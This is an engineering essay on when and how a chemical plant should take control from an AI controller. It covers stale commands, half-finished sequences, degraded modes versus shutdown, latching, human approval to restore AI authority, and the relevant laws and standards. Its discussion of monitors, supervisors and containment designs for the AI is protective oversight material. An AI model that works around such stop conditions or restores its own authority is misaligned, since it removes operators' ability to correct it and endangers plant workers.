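Stopping the AI controller doesn't cancel the commands it has already sent. Suppose it sends a flow set-point of 90 kg a minute, but the command is delayed in a busy gateway. Two seconds later, a stop condition switches the reactor to its fallback, and the flow rises to 200 kg a minute. The gateway then delivers the old command, and the flow falls to 90. Because the AI controller is off, the operator has no reason to suspect that it caused the drop.

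The receiving end therefore has to block old commands. The conventional controller can number each period in which the AI controller has authority and accept only commands with the current number. When a stop condition acts, the conventional controller changes the number before it starts the fallback. Every older command then fails the check, wherever it was waiting. The AI controller gets a new number only when someone restores its authority, so an old command can't take effect after a restart either.

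Some commands will take effect just before the stop but go unconfirmed. The fallback should therefore start from the measured valve position and flow, not from the AI controller's record of its last request. Those measurements must first pass the usual sensor checks.

### Half-finished sequences

A stop in the middle of a sequence can leave equipment in a condition its designers did not intend. Suppose the AI controller is switching from coolant pump A to pump B by closing A's valve, opening B's valve and starting pump B. If a stop condition freezes everything after the first step, the reactor receives no coolant and reaches the interlock's limit ten minutes later.

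It is better to start pump B, open its valve and confirm its flow before closing pump A's valve and stopping pump A. The reactor then has coolant at every step, so freezing the sequence is never immediately dangerous. Freezing can still leave both pumps running against each other, so the plant needs a rule for whether to reverse or finish the change. The conventional controller reverses the steps and stays on pump A if pump B's flow has not been confirmed, and otherwise finishes the change.

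Other sequences cannot be reversed. Operators cannot remove a catalyst from a mixture once it has dissolved, so if dosing stops halfway, they must either complete the dose or bring the batch to a safe state without the rest of it. Engineers have to choose between these options in advance for each step, because the operator who takes over may have only a few minutes to act.

The simplest protection is to have the AI controller only request a change, such as "switch to pump B", and leave the individual steps to a fixed program in the conventional controller. That program carries out the whole sequence, checks each step, and either finishes the sequence or reverses it. A stop condition can then remove the AI controller's authority at any moment without interrupting the change.

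## Should the plant continue in a degraded mode or shut down?

When a stop condition is met, the plant should decide separately whether the AI controller keeps its authority and whether the process keeps running. Shutting down the process requires stronger evidence than taking control from the AI, because a needless shutdown costs far more than a needless handover. Degraded operation falls between normal running and shutdown, and means running with reduced functions, narrower limits or less protection than normal.

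### Six options

The options below run from the mildest to the most drastic.

| Option | What it needs | In the example reactor |
|---|---|---|
| AI controller within narrower limits | Sound inputs, matching versions, confirmed commands, and fixed logic that enforces the limits | Coolant flow stays within 5% of the fallback's value |
| Last setting, held for a fixed time | A steady process, and a setting it could tolerate indefinitely | Flow stays at 100 kg a minute for 15 minutes |
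| Conventional control | Sensors and a valve that the fault has not affected | A temperature loop or a fixed high flow |
| Manual control | A practised operator, trustworthy displays and enough time | An operator sets the flow from the screen |
| Staged shutdown | Cooling, power and a working feed valve for several hours | Feed falls to zero in steps while coolant keeps flowing |
| Emergency shutdown | Valves or switches that the fault has not affected | Feed stops at once while coolant keeps flowing |

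A plant does not have to try each degraded mode before shutting down. If a reactor is warming up and its coolant valve is stuck, neither a controller nor an operator can change the flow, so the reactor has to go straight to shutdown.

Before a fault occurs, engineers need to choose the plant's options for running in a degraded mode or shutting down. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) recommends approved exit states for industrial robots because stopping a physical action midway can create a new risk. The PackML standard for packaging machines and the ISA-88 standard for batch processes may already define some of these states, but engineers should check what each one covers.

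### When holding the last setting is dangerous

Holding the last setting can be unsafe because an AI controller sometimes chooses a setting that is right for only a few minutes. Suppose a pause in the feed has cooled the reactor to 70 °C. When the feed resumes, the controller cuts the coolant from 100 to 20 kg a minute to warm the mixture. It would normally raise the flow again at its next action, but if it is stopped before then, holding the last setting keeps the flow at 20 kg a minute.

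By the earlier heat calculation, coolant flowing at 20 kg a minute warms by 50 °C in the jacket, and the reactor eventually settles at 100 °C, the interlock's limit. If the reaction gives off a constant 70 kW, the reactor is back at 80 °C after 15 minutes, as intended. But if a stop condition freezes the flow at 20 kg a minute, the temperature reaches about 94 °C after an hour. The real temperature would be higher, because a hotter mixture reacts faster and so releases heat faster.

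The plant should hold only settings that the process could tolerate indefinitely. At 90 kg a minute, a steady reactor would settle at about 80.6 °C. A simple rule could hold any flow between 90 and 110 kg a minute and switch to the fallback outside that range. The monitor also needs a working temperature reading throughout the hold, in case the feed becomes more concentrated.

### Air France 447

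Manual control is a poor immediate response when the inputs have failed, because the operator may have no better information than the AI controller had. The crash of Air France flight 447 on 1 June 2009 is the best-known example, although its autopilot was conventional.

Ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes on Air France Flight 447, according to the French air-accident investigators' *Final Report* (BEA, 2012). The speed readings were briefly inconsistent, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to a different mode. The crew then made control inputs that destabilised the aircraft, and they did not connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it. The captain was on his rest break. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither copilot had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, and it left its safe flight envelope less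 than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft descended from 35,000 feet to the Atlantic in four and a half minutes, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, and all 228 people on board died.

The autopilot was probably right to disconnect, since it could not tell which speed was correct. But nothing flew the aircraft while the pilots worked out what had happened. Under the procedure they missed, pilots hold a known pitch and engine thrust until they have a speed they can trust, so a fixed setting would have been a good fallback.

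The example reactor is slower, but an operator may still have little time. Suppose the operator takes over at 85 °C while the temperature is rising by 2 °C a minute. The reactor will reach the interlock's limit in 7.5 minutes and the coolant takes 4 minutes to work, so the operator has 3.5 minutes to understand the fault and act. At 4 °C a minute, the reactor would reach the limit in 3.75 minutes, before the coolant could work.

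Conventional control should therefore take over first, and an operator should take over only after accepting control on the screen. The screen should show which input failed, which measurements are still reliable, the current flow and its trend, the time left and the procedure to follow. Operators can lose their manual skills, which is another reason not to make an unprepared person the first fallback.

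### Texas City and the danger of restarting

Stopping a plant whenever there is doubt still carries risk, because the plant has to start again afterwards. On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a tower that separates light from heavy hydrocarbons after a maintenance outage. The CSB, the US board that investigates chemical accidents, found that they pumped flammable liquid into the tower for over three hours without removing any, because an operator had closed the outlet valve.

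At 1:04 p.m. the liquid in the tower was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet and falling. A separate high-level alarm did not sound, and the tower had no automatic device to stop the filling. The liquid overflowed, relief valves opened, and fuel erupted from a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud. The explosion at 1:20 killed 15 people and injured 180.

Staff had already reported faults in the level indicator, the sight glass and a pressure valve. In its preliminary findings, CSB (2005) concluded that BP should not have started the tower in that condition. The operators were probably tired, having worked 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row. BP had not assigned the extra control-room operator that its staffing assessment recommended for every start-up of the unit. Most earlier start-ups had produced high levels in the tower, and neither BP nor the previous owner had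 investigated them.

Some of these conditions are common. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Process Safety Beacon* (2005) lists inexact instructions, little practice, valves in the wrong position and pressure to resume production. CSB (2005) adds that during a start-up, many automatic systems run under manual control while many other activities are under way.

An AI controller is badly suited to start-up because its training data contain few examples of it. A fixed sequence should bring the reactor to steady running before anyone considers restoring the AI. The sequence should keep the feed closed until the instruments it depends on have passed a test, and it should compare the amount of liquid entering with the amount leaving. At Texas City, the operators' screen did not make it clear that more liquid was entering than leaving.

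Changing the control system during an outage makes the restart more dangerous. In 2008, a runaway reaction killed two workers at a Bayer CropScience plant in West Virginia while the plant was restarting with an upgraded control system. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the plant had not tested and calibrated the equipment, and that operators had too little training on the new controls. Engineers who retrain an AI model while a plant is down should not let the retrained model control the restart.

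### Comparing the two risks

The decision depends on whether continuing until the repair is done is riskier than shutting down and restarting. Suppose a self-test finds a fault in the interlock's thermometer, and technicians need 24 hours to replace it. The AI controller is off, and the fallback holds the temperature. As in the earlier bypass example, an operator with a separate thermometer stands in for the interlock and misses one demand in ten.

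> risk of continuing = demands a year × repair time in years × probability that the remaining protection fails

With one demand a year, this is the 0.00027 hazardous events calculated for that bypass.

The risk of a restart is much harder to estimate. In a digest of start-up accidents, the CSB cites an industry finding that incidents happen five times more often during start-up than in normal operation. The finding is based on loss data from 1992, and "five times" is ambiguous. The example reactor normally has 0.01 hazardous events a year. If "five times" refers to the rate per hour, the probability of a hazardous event during a 12-hour start-up is about 0.00007. If it means five times as many incidents in total, and the reactor starts twice a year, the probability per start-up is 0.025, over 350 times as high.

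The digest also says that most incidents happen during start-up, which fits the higher figure better. But of the 38 major incidents that the CSB investigated between 1998 and 2005, only three occurred while continuous equipment was starting up. Applying that ratio to the reactor gives about 0.0004 per start-up. None of these figures is reliable, since the CSB chooses which accidents to investigate and its count of three leaves out batch processes. The calculation below assumes 0.0005 for a shutdown and restart together.

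| Assumption | Continue until repaired | Shut down and restart | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.00027 | 0.0005 | Continue |
| Nobody watches the separate thermometer | 0.0027 | 0.0005 | Shut down |
| The repair takes three days | 0.0008 | 0.0005 | Shut down |
| The fallback causes four demands a year | 0.0011 | 0.0005 | Shut down |
| A shutdown and restart carry the lowest estimated risk | 0.00027 | 0.00007 | Shut down |
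| Technicians can repair it only with the reactor stopped | 0.00077 | 0.0005 | Shut down |

Under the original assumptions, continuing is slightly safer than shutting down. Shutting down becomes safer if the operator misses more than about 18% of demands, rather than the assumed 10%, or if the repair takes longer than about 44 hours. In the last row, the plant has to shut down either way, so continuing only adds risk. A short delay can still be sensible if it lets a rested day crew do the work.

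The restart risk is the least certain figure. If it were 0.025, continuing in degraded mode would look safer for three months, which should make engineers suspicious of the estimate. Engineers have more control over the operator's attention, and can improve it by, for instance, relieving the operator of all other duties.

The comparison deliberately leaves out lost production. With the earlier costs of $50 million for an explosion and $200,000 for a trip, the expected cost is about $137,000 for continuing for a day with nobody watching and $225,000 for shutting down and restarting. A manager who compared only money would therefore keep the plant running, although that makes an explosion more than five times as likely.

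The decision is easier for most stop conditions. If the AI controller has failed but the interlock and the fallback are healthy, the plant returns to conventional control with normal protection. It can run that way for weeks, provided conventional control places no more demands on the interlock than it is rated for.

A plant should continue in a degraded mode only if the comparison favors it, the fallback is healthy, the remaining protection is adequate and someone has set a deadline. Without a deadline, the comparison can justify one extension after another. Each extra 24 hours adds a risk of only 0.00027, so at the end of each day, continuing still looks better than shutting down. After 30 days, the accumulated risk is 0.008, which is 16 times the risk of the shutdown the plant avoided.

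### Deadlines in nuclear plants

US nuclear plants have used such deadlines for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Standard Technical Specifications* are a template for the operating limits in a plant's licence. They set out what a plant must do when required equipment fails and the maximum time it may take, called the completion time. For example, pressurised-water plants made by Combustion Engineering had 72 hours to repair one of two systems that spray water inside the containment building. The commission's *Notice of Availability of Model License Amendment Request and Safety Evaluation* offered an extension to seven days.

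If the plant misses a deadline and no other action applies, a general rule called LCO 3.0.3 takes effect. *Proposal to Revise LCO 3.0.3* (Murry, 2020) quotes the version for pressurised-water reactors, which requires the plant to begin acting within 1 hour and to reach hot standby within 7 hours, hot shutdown within 13 and cold shutdown within 37. The operators can stop the shutdown if they correct the fault before it is complete.

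This shuts the plant down in stages on a timetable, without requiring a new decision from managers who would prefer to keep producing. At Buncefield, by contrast, a heavily used petrol tank operated without its high-level switch for at least nine months.

Some losses allow no time for repair. If every required monitor for reactor coolant leaks is out of service, the specifications require the plant to enter LCO 3.0.3 immediately, according to a draft revision published by the NRC. The operators could no longer tell whether coolant was leaking. An industrial plant could treat the loss of every trustworthy temperature reading the same way.

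Completion times tend to get longer. The NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011, revised 2021) says that proposed changes have typically relaxed a deadline or made tests less frequent. To justify such a change, a plant has to show that several layers of defence remain, that safety margins are sufficient and that any increase in risk is small, and it has to monitor the results. The NRC has accepted, with limitations, an industry method for extending completion times based on calculated risk.

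Under this model, the example reactor could have 24 hours for an interlock repair, well inside the 44-hour limit. The clock should start when the fault is discovered, even if the spare part arrives later. If the repair isn't finished in time, operators begin a staged shutdown within an hour. Long deadlines like these can supplement the fast triggers but not replace them.

### Stop by default or continue by default?

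Whether a plant should stop or continue by default depends on what happens after a stop. A rule of always stopping when in doubt does not rely on tired people making subtle judgements under pressure. It is also easy to test and keeps temporary arrangements from becoming permanent. Continuing by default avoids unnecessary restarts and keeps essential equipment running.

Stopping is the better default for a robot arm that can brake safely in half a second, because an unnecessary stop may waste two minutes and restarting adds almost no risk. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) puts a safe stop first in its order of fallbacks. Engineers verify the braking manoeuvre in advance for every state in which the robot may operate. If stopping doesn't resolve the problem, the robot backs up to an earlier position, then plans again, and finally calls for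 a human operator.

Zhong and colleagues' learned risk predictor missed 14% of collisions in simulation, which is one reason to base the stop on fixed checks. They also want designers to report how often a robot uses each fallback, because a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping is not useful.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) contrasts the red button on an escalator with the sequenced shutdown of a process plant. Even on an escalator, an unwarranted stop can injure people, but failing to stop can be worse. In February 2026, a man caught in an escalator near Boston lay there for more than twenty minutes while riders passed the button, and he died ten days later. His case supports making urgent stops automatic, even where anyone present is allowed to press the button.

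Stopping by default works much less well for a process that still needs cooling after it stops. In the example reactor, a stop that also shut off the coolant pump would create the hazard it was meant to prevent. At Three Mile Island, the core partly melted after the nuclear reactor had shut down as designed.

A process can remain dangerous long after a shutdown. In 2002, a distillation column exploded at First Chemical Corporation in Mississippi, five weeks after the company had shut it down. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that steam had leaked through closed valves and heated 1,200 gallons of a reactive chemical left in the column, which operators thought was isolated. A plant therefore has to keep measuring temperature and pressure after a shutdown until the vessel is empty or the material in it is stable.

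Continuing by default also has problems. It would be reckless for the robot arm, and in the reactor it would leave a faulty AI controller in charge while engineers argued about the evidence. The reactor needs one default for the AI controller's authority and another for the process. Any serious doubt should remove the controller's authority, while the process should continue on a healthy fallback until the deadline. If the fallback or the protection is also in doubt, the default should be a staged shutdown with the coolant running.

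### A response for every trigger

The table applies this to the example reactor. The time limits combine earlier calculations with assumed deadlines, and a real plant would have to work out its own. "Fallback" means conventional control that does not depend on the failed part.

| Trigger | Immediate response | Time limit | Escalate when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature missing, frozen or implausible | Fallback at a fixed high flow | 8 hours | No independent temperature reading remains: cut the feed |
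| Feed concentration out of date | AI controller uses the last value | 1 hour | Time runs out or the feed tank changes: fallback |
| Optional input missing | AI controller uses a fixed substitute | End of the next day shift | Five inputs fail together: fallback |
| AI controller's heartbeat lost | Hold the last flow if it is between 90 and 110 kg a minute | 30 seconds | Time runs out: fallback. Operators' screens fail too: staged shutdown |
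| Unfamiliar inputs | Reject the action and hold the flow | 15 minutes per action | Third rejection in a row, or the temperature moves by 2 °C: fallback |
| Drift in the model's predictions | AI controller stays within 5% of the fallback's flow | End of the next day shift | Time runs out or sensors disagree: fallback |
| Version mismatch that can change a command or its effect | Fallback | Until engineers approve a complete set | The mismatch affects every fallback: staged shutdown |
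| Two safety overrides in a week | Fallback | Until engineers review them | The fallback cannot hold the temperature: staged shutdown |
| High total override rate | AI controller stays within 5% of the fallback's flow | End of the next day shift | Nobody completes the review: fallback |
| Interlock fails its self-test, or someone bypasses it | Fallback, with an operator at the pump switch | 24 hours | Time runs out or the operator has to leave: staged shutdown |
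| Interlock trips | Feed stays off, coolant on the fallback | Until a person resets it | Temperature keeps rising: emergency plan |
| Interlock fails to act | Stop the feed pump, keep the coolant running | None | Feed still flows: shut it off upstream and start the emergency plan |
| Command unconfirmed | Block new commands; resend once if the network lost it | 2 minutes | Still unconfirmed: fallback. Valve stuck and reactor warming: cut the feed |
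| Coolant flow below its minimum for 3 minutes | Fallback | 1 minute to switch | Flow does not recover within another minute: cut the feed |
| Temperature on course to reach 100 °C within 5 minutes | Fallback | 5 minutes | Temperature still rising: cut the feed |

The fixed high coolant flow has a time limit because unreacted feed can build up. If operators see signs of buildup, they should reduce the feed first and lower the coolant flow only when they have a trustworthy temperature reading.

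### Several triggers at once

Fifteen triggers can combine into 105 pairs and 455 groups of three, too many for engineers to write a separate response for each, so the plant needs a general rule. When several triggers fire at once, the plant should use the most protective response for which the equipment still works.

Risks multiply when one fault makes demands more frequent and another weakens the protection. Suppose operators run the reactor by hand and cause ten demands a year instead of one. With a working interlock, the risk is 0.00027 a day. The risk is the same under the normal fallback if the interlock is missing and an attentive operator serves as backup. Either condition alone might be acceptable for a day.

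Together, they raise the risk to 0.0027 a day. If the same operator has to control the flow and watch for danger, the chance of missing a demand might rise from 10% to 30%, which would raise the risk to 0.008 a day. After about an hour and a half, continuing would then be riskier than shutting down and restarting, so the plant should shut down while it still has time to do so in stages.

The decision to shut down should depend on whether the plant still has a healthy fallback, adequate protection and a trustworthy temperature reading, rather than on how many triggers are active. One failed network switch can interrupt an input, the heartbeat and the confirmation of a command at once. If the conventional controller has its own thermometer and a direct connection to the valve, it can still run the reactor safely, and shutting down because of the three triggers would be an overreaction. For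 combinations that nobody has analysed, a staged shutdown is a sensible default, similar to what LCO 3.0.3 requires in a nuclear plant.

### Latching and repeated switching

An intermittent fault can repeatedly return control to the AI controller unless the stop is latched, meaning that it holds until someone releases it.

*Beyond Fail-Safe*, by Bhanot (2026), a contributor to a software website, includes a code example that shows how easily designers can leave out the latch. The program adds 1.5 points to a fault score for each second that a vehicle's sensor is faulty and subtracts 1 point for each healthy second. The vehicle slows down at 3 points and begins an emergency stop at 6, after four seconds of fault. Bhanot intends the emergency stop for severe or permanent faults, but one healthy second lowers the score to 5, and the code returns the vehicle to reduced-speed driving. Five more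 healthy seconds restore normal driving.

Automatic recovery is reasonable after a missed reading that led to one rejected action. A stop that removed the AI controller's authority should latch, and so should any trip of the process.

Latching also limits repeated switching between controllers, which a minimum dwell time only slows down. If each controller has to run for at least an hour, control can still switch 24 times a day. A plant could therefore also count stops and, after the third in 24 hours, keep the AI controller off until an engineer has found the cause.

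Choosing the dwell time is difficult too, because the calculation usually requires full knowledge of how the process responds. Chekan and colleagues developed a way to estimate the dwell time from data as the system runs, but their guarantees apply to linear models. For a real reactor, engineers would probably do better to measure how long it takes to settle after a handover and add a margin.

### Smooth transfer

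A handover should not disturb the process by itself. Suppose the fallback calculates the coolant flow as follows:

> flow = 5 × (reactor temperature − 80) + stored sum

The stored sum is the correction that grows while the temperature is too high. At 84 °C, the first term is 20 kg a minute. If the AI controller's last flow was 100 kg a minute, the software should set the stored sum to 80 so that the fallback starts at 100 and adjusts from there. If the sum started at zero, the flow would drop to 20, and the reactor would eventually reach 100 °C at that flow.

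But a smooth transfer can also carry a fault over to the fallback. If the AI controller has just cut the flow to 5 kg a minute, a fallback that starts at that rate may raise the flow too late. The transfer should be smooth only if the plant could safely hold the current flow. Otherwise, the fallback should move quickly to its fixed high flow.

### Who may restore the AI controller?

Neither the AI controller nor another AI agent should ever restore the controller's authority. Gill-Lakhowal notes that withdrawn authority differs from a fault, and that a safe action can still be unauthorised. The controller therefore needs a person's permission to resume control, even when its inputs and commands are all healthy again.

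Laws and guidelines offer little help with this decision. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that none fully specified when operation may resume.

The person who decides whether to restore AI control should be able to judge the cause of the stop. After a brief data gap, the shift operator could restore control once the cause is known and the readings have been good and the temperature steady for an hour. After a version mismatch or drift, a control engineer should confirm that the complete set matches its approved manifest and that technicians have checked the instruments. A review of overrides should also involve the operators who made them, since they may know why the controller was wrong.

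Returning to normal operation after an interlock trip requires stronger evidence. A process safety engineer should establish the cause and see a successful test of the interlock, and the shift supervisor should confirm that no bypass remains. Nobody responsible for meeting the production target should be able to approve the return alone. The CSB found that staff at Texas City ticked off safety requirements that they had not met, so the approval should include the measurements and test results themselves.

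Control can then return to the model in the two steps suggested for a new model, but faster. The model first calculates flows for an hour without sending them, and then its flows stay within 5% of the fallback's value for a day. Any new trigger during that day returns the reactor to its fallback and restarts the approval process. If an urgent order makes the wait inconvenient, the plant can keep producing on the fallback.

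## What do standards and laws require?

None of the main rules contains a list of triggers like the one for the example reactor. US process-safety law, written long before AI controllers, comes closest because it requires companies to state in advance when operators must shut down. The newer rules on AI mostly call for a way to stop the system and let the company decide when to use it.

The rules also differ in legal force. A company that breaks a law can be fined or have its plant closed. Standards are normally voluntary, but following one is the usual way to show that equipment meets the law. Guidance isn't legally binding, though after an accident investigators may ask why a company ignored it.

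### Process-safety law

The US workplace-safety agency OSHA issued its process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, in 1992. It applies to plants that hold more than set amounts of hazardous chemicals. Their written operating procedures must state the conditions that require an emergency shutdown and assign the shutdown to "qualified operators", who must carry it out "in a safe and timely manner". Perez notes that the rule's maintenance duties also cover controls and emergency shutdown systems.

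For the example reactor, the procedures might require operators to stop the feed when no trustworthy temperature reading remains. The company must write such conditions down, but it chooses them itself. The rule does not cover when a plant must take control away from an AI controller. But installing an AI controller would normally count as a change to the process, so the company would first have to review the effect on safety.

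The rule also gives some standards indirect legal force, because it requires employers to document that their equipment follows recognised good engineering practice. For interlocks, that usually means following IEC 61511, which has a US edition.

In Europe, the Seveso III Directive requires operators of major-hazard sites to demonstrate in a safety report that their protection is adequate. This requirement covers an AI controller only indirectly, as one possible source of failure.

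### The EU AI Act

The AI Act contains the most direct legal requirement for a stop, which applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

This requirement describes a stop that a person starts, so an AI controller with a working stop button and no automatic stop conditions could satisfy it. The stop also halts the AI system rather than the process. Halting the AI controller just after it cut the coolant to warm a cold mixture would leave the example reactor overheating. A sensible reading of "safe state" would rule this out, but Perez notes that such requirements rarely settle what the term means.

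Article 15 partly fills the gap by requiring high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this, so a fallback would help a company comply but isn't compulsory. Article 26 also requires a company to suspend its use of a high-risk system when the company has "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk. Perez objects that the Act doesn't specify who may order the suspension, on what evidence, or when operation may resume.

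Many AI controllers in chemical plants probably fall outside these duties. Under the 2024 text, an industrial AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component either in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or of a product, such as a machine or a pressure vessel, that an outside body must assess under EU product law. The text does not list chemical production itself as a high-risk use.

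The Act's definition of a safety component includes a part whose failure endangers people or property, which could describe an AI controller that sets a coolant flow. But the Act's preamble describes the safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but aren't needed to run it, such as water-pressure monitoring. An AI controller that runs the pumps of a heating network could meet the definition without fitting that description. If the preamble's description applies, software that only monitors the network would face stricter rules than software that controls it, which seems backwards.

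None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU's amendment to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as heating and electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation applies earlier, from 20 January 2027, and its duties are closer to engineering practice. Whoever makes or supplies the machine must ensure that no hazardous situation results from a fault in the control system's hardware or logic, or from losing and regaining power or a network connection. The duty covering lost power and connections comes close to a stop condition for missing inputs, although the manufacturer still has to choose the timeout.

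For machines whose behaviour evolves as they learn, the regulation also requires that the control system not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Emergency stops must latch, so that releasing the button permits a restart but does not cause one.

These rules suit a packaging robot better than a reactor. A robot's maker can define its movement space and fence it off, whereas the danger in the reactor comes from its temperature. The regulation would cover the coolant pump as a machine, but the pump's maker may know nothing about the chemistry in the vessel, which determines how hazardous it is to stop the pump.

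The 2026 amendment also changed how the Machinery Regulation relates to the AI Act. The AI Act's 2024 text applied its high-risk duties directly to machinery, so one machine could come under both laws. For some other products, such as aircraft and cars, the EU must first write comparable AI requirements into the law for that product. A machine builder needs to check which arrangement the amended text uses for machinery. If it uses the second, Article 14's stop procedure would bind the builder only once machinery law included it.

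### Functional-safety standards

IEC 61511 is based on IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard. ISO/IEC observe that mature functional-safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it, which is a serious obstacle to putting a learned model inside an interlock. It is less of an obstacle to using an AI controller, because IEC 61508 is already written on the assumption that ordinary control systems fail, and it requires separate protection against the consequences.

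The standard also limits how reliable engineers may assume a control system to be in their safety calculations if it was not designed as a safety system. They may not claim a dangerous failure rate below 0.00001 per hour, or about one dangerous failure every 11 years. Even if the supplier of an AI controller promises one in a century, the interlock must be good enough for one every 11 years. This seems sensible for a model that nobody can fully verify.

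The ISO/IEC technical report sorts AI by its relation to the safety function. Level A covers AI inside a safety-related system, and level B covers AI that helps to develop one. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the process needs protection. At level D, separation and limits on the AI's behaviour keep it from affecting the safety function.

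The AI controller in the example reactor is at level C, because running the reactor hotter increases the demands on the interlock. Fixed limits outside the AI controller could support a case for level D, but only if they kept the controller from both raising the demand rate and reaching the interlock's settings.

The difference matters because the report also sorts AI by how well engineers can assure it. If existing standards don't fully cover a model, engineers may be able to add tests and other measures. For the hardest class, ISO/IEC knew of no adequate method in 2024 at levels A to C. At level D, engineers can apply the usual risk-reduction concepts to any model, even one that keeps learning while it runs. The scheme allows only offline training at the other levels. A plant may therefore gain more by separating its AI controller from its protection system than by trying to certify the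 model.

ISO/IEC describe three designs for containing a model, and regard any one of them as potentially sufficient:

- A monitor switches to a non-AI backup, which can be another controller or a "failsafe null action" such as turning the power off.
- A supervisor restricts the AI to actions within safe limits.
- Several models run together and vote or combine their answers.

ISO/IEC also say the monitor should ensure that the backup can still bring the process to a safe state, which would rule out cutting power to the reactor's coolant pump. They warn that crude limits can make the AI merely imitate the limiter. They suggest using different teams, data, sensors and hardware for voting models, so that the models are less likely to share an error.

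A technical report only gives information, but the draft ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to include requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says the work is needed because existing functional-safety standards don't comprehensively cover safety-critical AI, which makes such AI hard for industry to adopt. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN, Part 1 will set requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. The requirements will cover non-AI safety functions that protect a system using AI, as in the example reactor.

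ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the proposal for Part 2, describes guidance from a joint group of AI and functional-safety experts. Part 3, which will give examples, was at the committee-draft stage when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. Until the series is final, a plant can borrow ideas from it but can't claim to comply with it.

### The December 2025 guidance

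The guidance that CISA, Australia's ASD and their partner agencies published on 3 December 2025 is voluntary, but it comes closer than the AI Act to describing stop conditions. It recommends that companies have a way to return to conventional or manual control and set thresholds for doing so, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below required levels of performance or safety. It also recommends limiting active control by AI when no person is involved.

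They expect every AI system to add new ways for a plant to fail. Companies should include these failures in their existing safety and incident-response procedures, along with how to bypass or replace the AI. The example reactor's emergency procedure would then need a page on what operators do when the AI controller stops or keeps running on bad data. Supplier contracts should state when the company can switch AI features off, and should leave that control with the company.

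The guidance gives no numerical threshold for when a plant should take control away from an AI. Its few numbers come from a hypothetical generator maintenance system that has to predict failures 30 days ahead, cut downtime by 25% and use no more than 80% of the network's capacity.

Process safety times differ so much that a single threshold for every plant would make little sense, but the agencies could have asked companies to derive each threshold from the process safety time and record the calculation so that an inspector could check it. Without that requirement, a plant with a 30-minute timeout on the same reactor could claim to have followed the advice.

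The agencies ask companies to know how often an AI system will produce false positives and false negatives, and to compare the number of false positives with the number of real events. A plant could do the same for its stop triggers.

CISA and its partners also explain why other rules lack the numbers. They write that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards of industrial plants. The three AI standards documents they list, all from the European body ETSI, concern security.

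| Rule | Force | Does it name a trigger? | Does it require a safe stop? | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US process-safety rule | Binding | The plant must write down its conditions for emergency shutdown | Yes, for the process | Qualified operators carry out the shutdown |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | No | Yes, for the AI system | Required |
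| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding from January 2027 | Partly: faults, lost power and lost connections must not cause a hazard | Yes, for the machine | Correction must always be possible |
| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Used to show compliance | The hazard analysis sets one for each safety function | Yes, for the process | Includes controls on bypasses |
| ISO/IEC's technical report | Information only | Suggests monitoring inputs and outputs | Suggests a backup or fixed limits | Not its main subject |
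| CISA's guidance | Voluntary | Asks the plant to set thresholds, without values | Asks for a return to conventional or manual control | Recommended |

### Who has the authority to stop a plant?

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez argues that a stop button is useless unless the law also settles who may press it, what evidence justifies pressing it and whose knowledge counts. He uses the process plant to show that the person who notices a danger may lack the authority to stop the process. US federal law assigns emergency shutdown to qualified operators, while the worker who first notices a leak may have only the right to refuse work that he reasonably believes could kill or seriously injure him.

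California narrowed this gap after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Refineries there must let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a process hazard and let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

An OSHA inspector who finds an imminent danger at a US plant can't close it. The Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court for an order, which must allow people to stop the work safely. The US Environmental Protection Agency can issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, when going to court is impracticable. European governments have to prohibit a major-hazard site from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient.

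Perez thinks AI makes the problem worse because the developer, the company using an AI system and the cloud provider may each be able to stop only part of it. Only seven of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed contain binding requirements to stop. He also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nothing stopped the AI.

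That figure probably overstates how often stops fail, since a stop that prevents harm is unlikely to appear in a database of harmful incidents. The breakdown of cases where a stop had been possible but nobody made one is more useful. In cases of informational or economic harm, usually nobody had the legal authority to act, while in cases involving physical harm or AI agents, the technical means were usually missing.

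This weakens Perez's claim that stopping is "not, at bottom, an engineering problem", at least for industrial plants. Supervisors at Buncefield had the authority to press their red button, but nobody had connected it. When a toxic gas release killed four workers at DuPont's La Porte plant in 2014, operators blamed the alarms on a familiar fault. Clearer legal authority would not have helped in either case. Courts and inspectors are also too slow to stop a runaway reaction, but they can deal with a plant that keeps running without its protection, or with a defective AI controller that many plants use.

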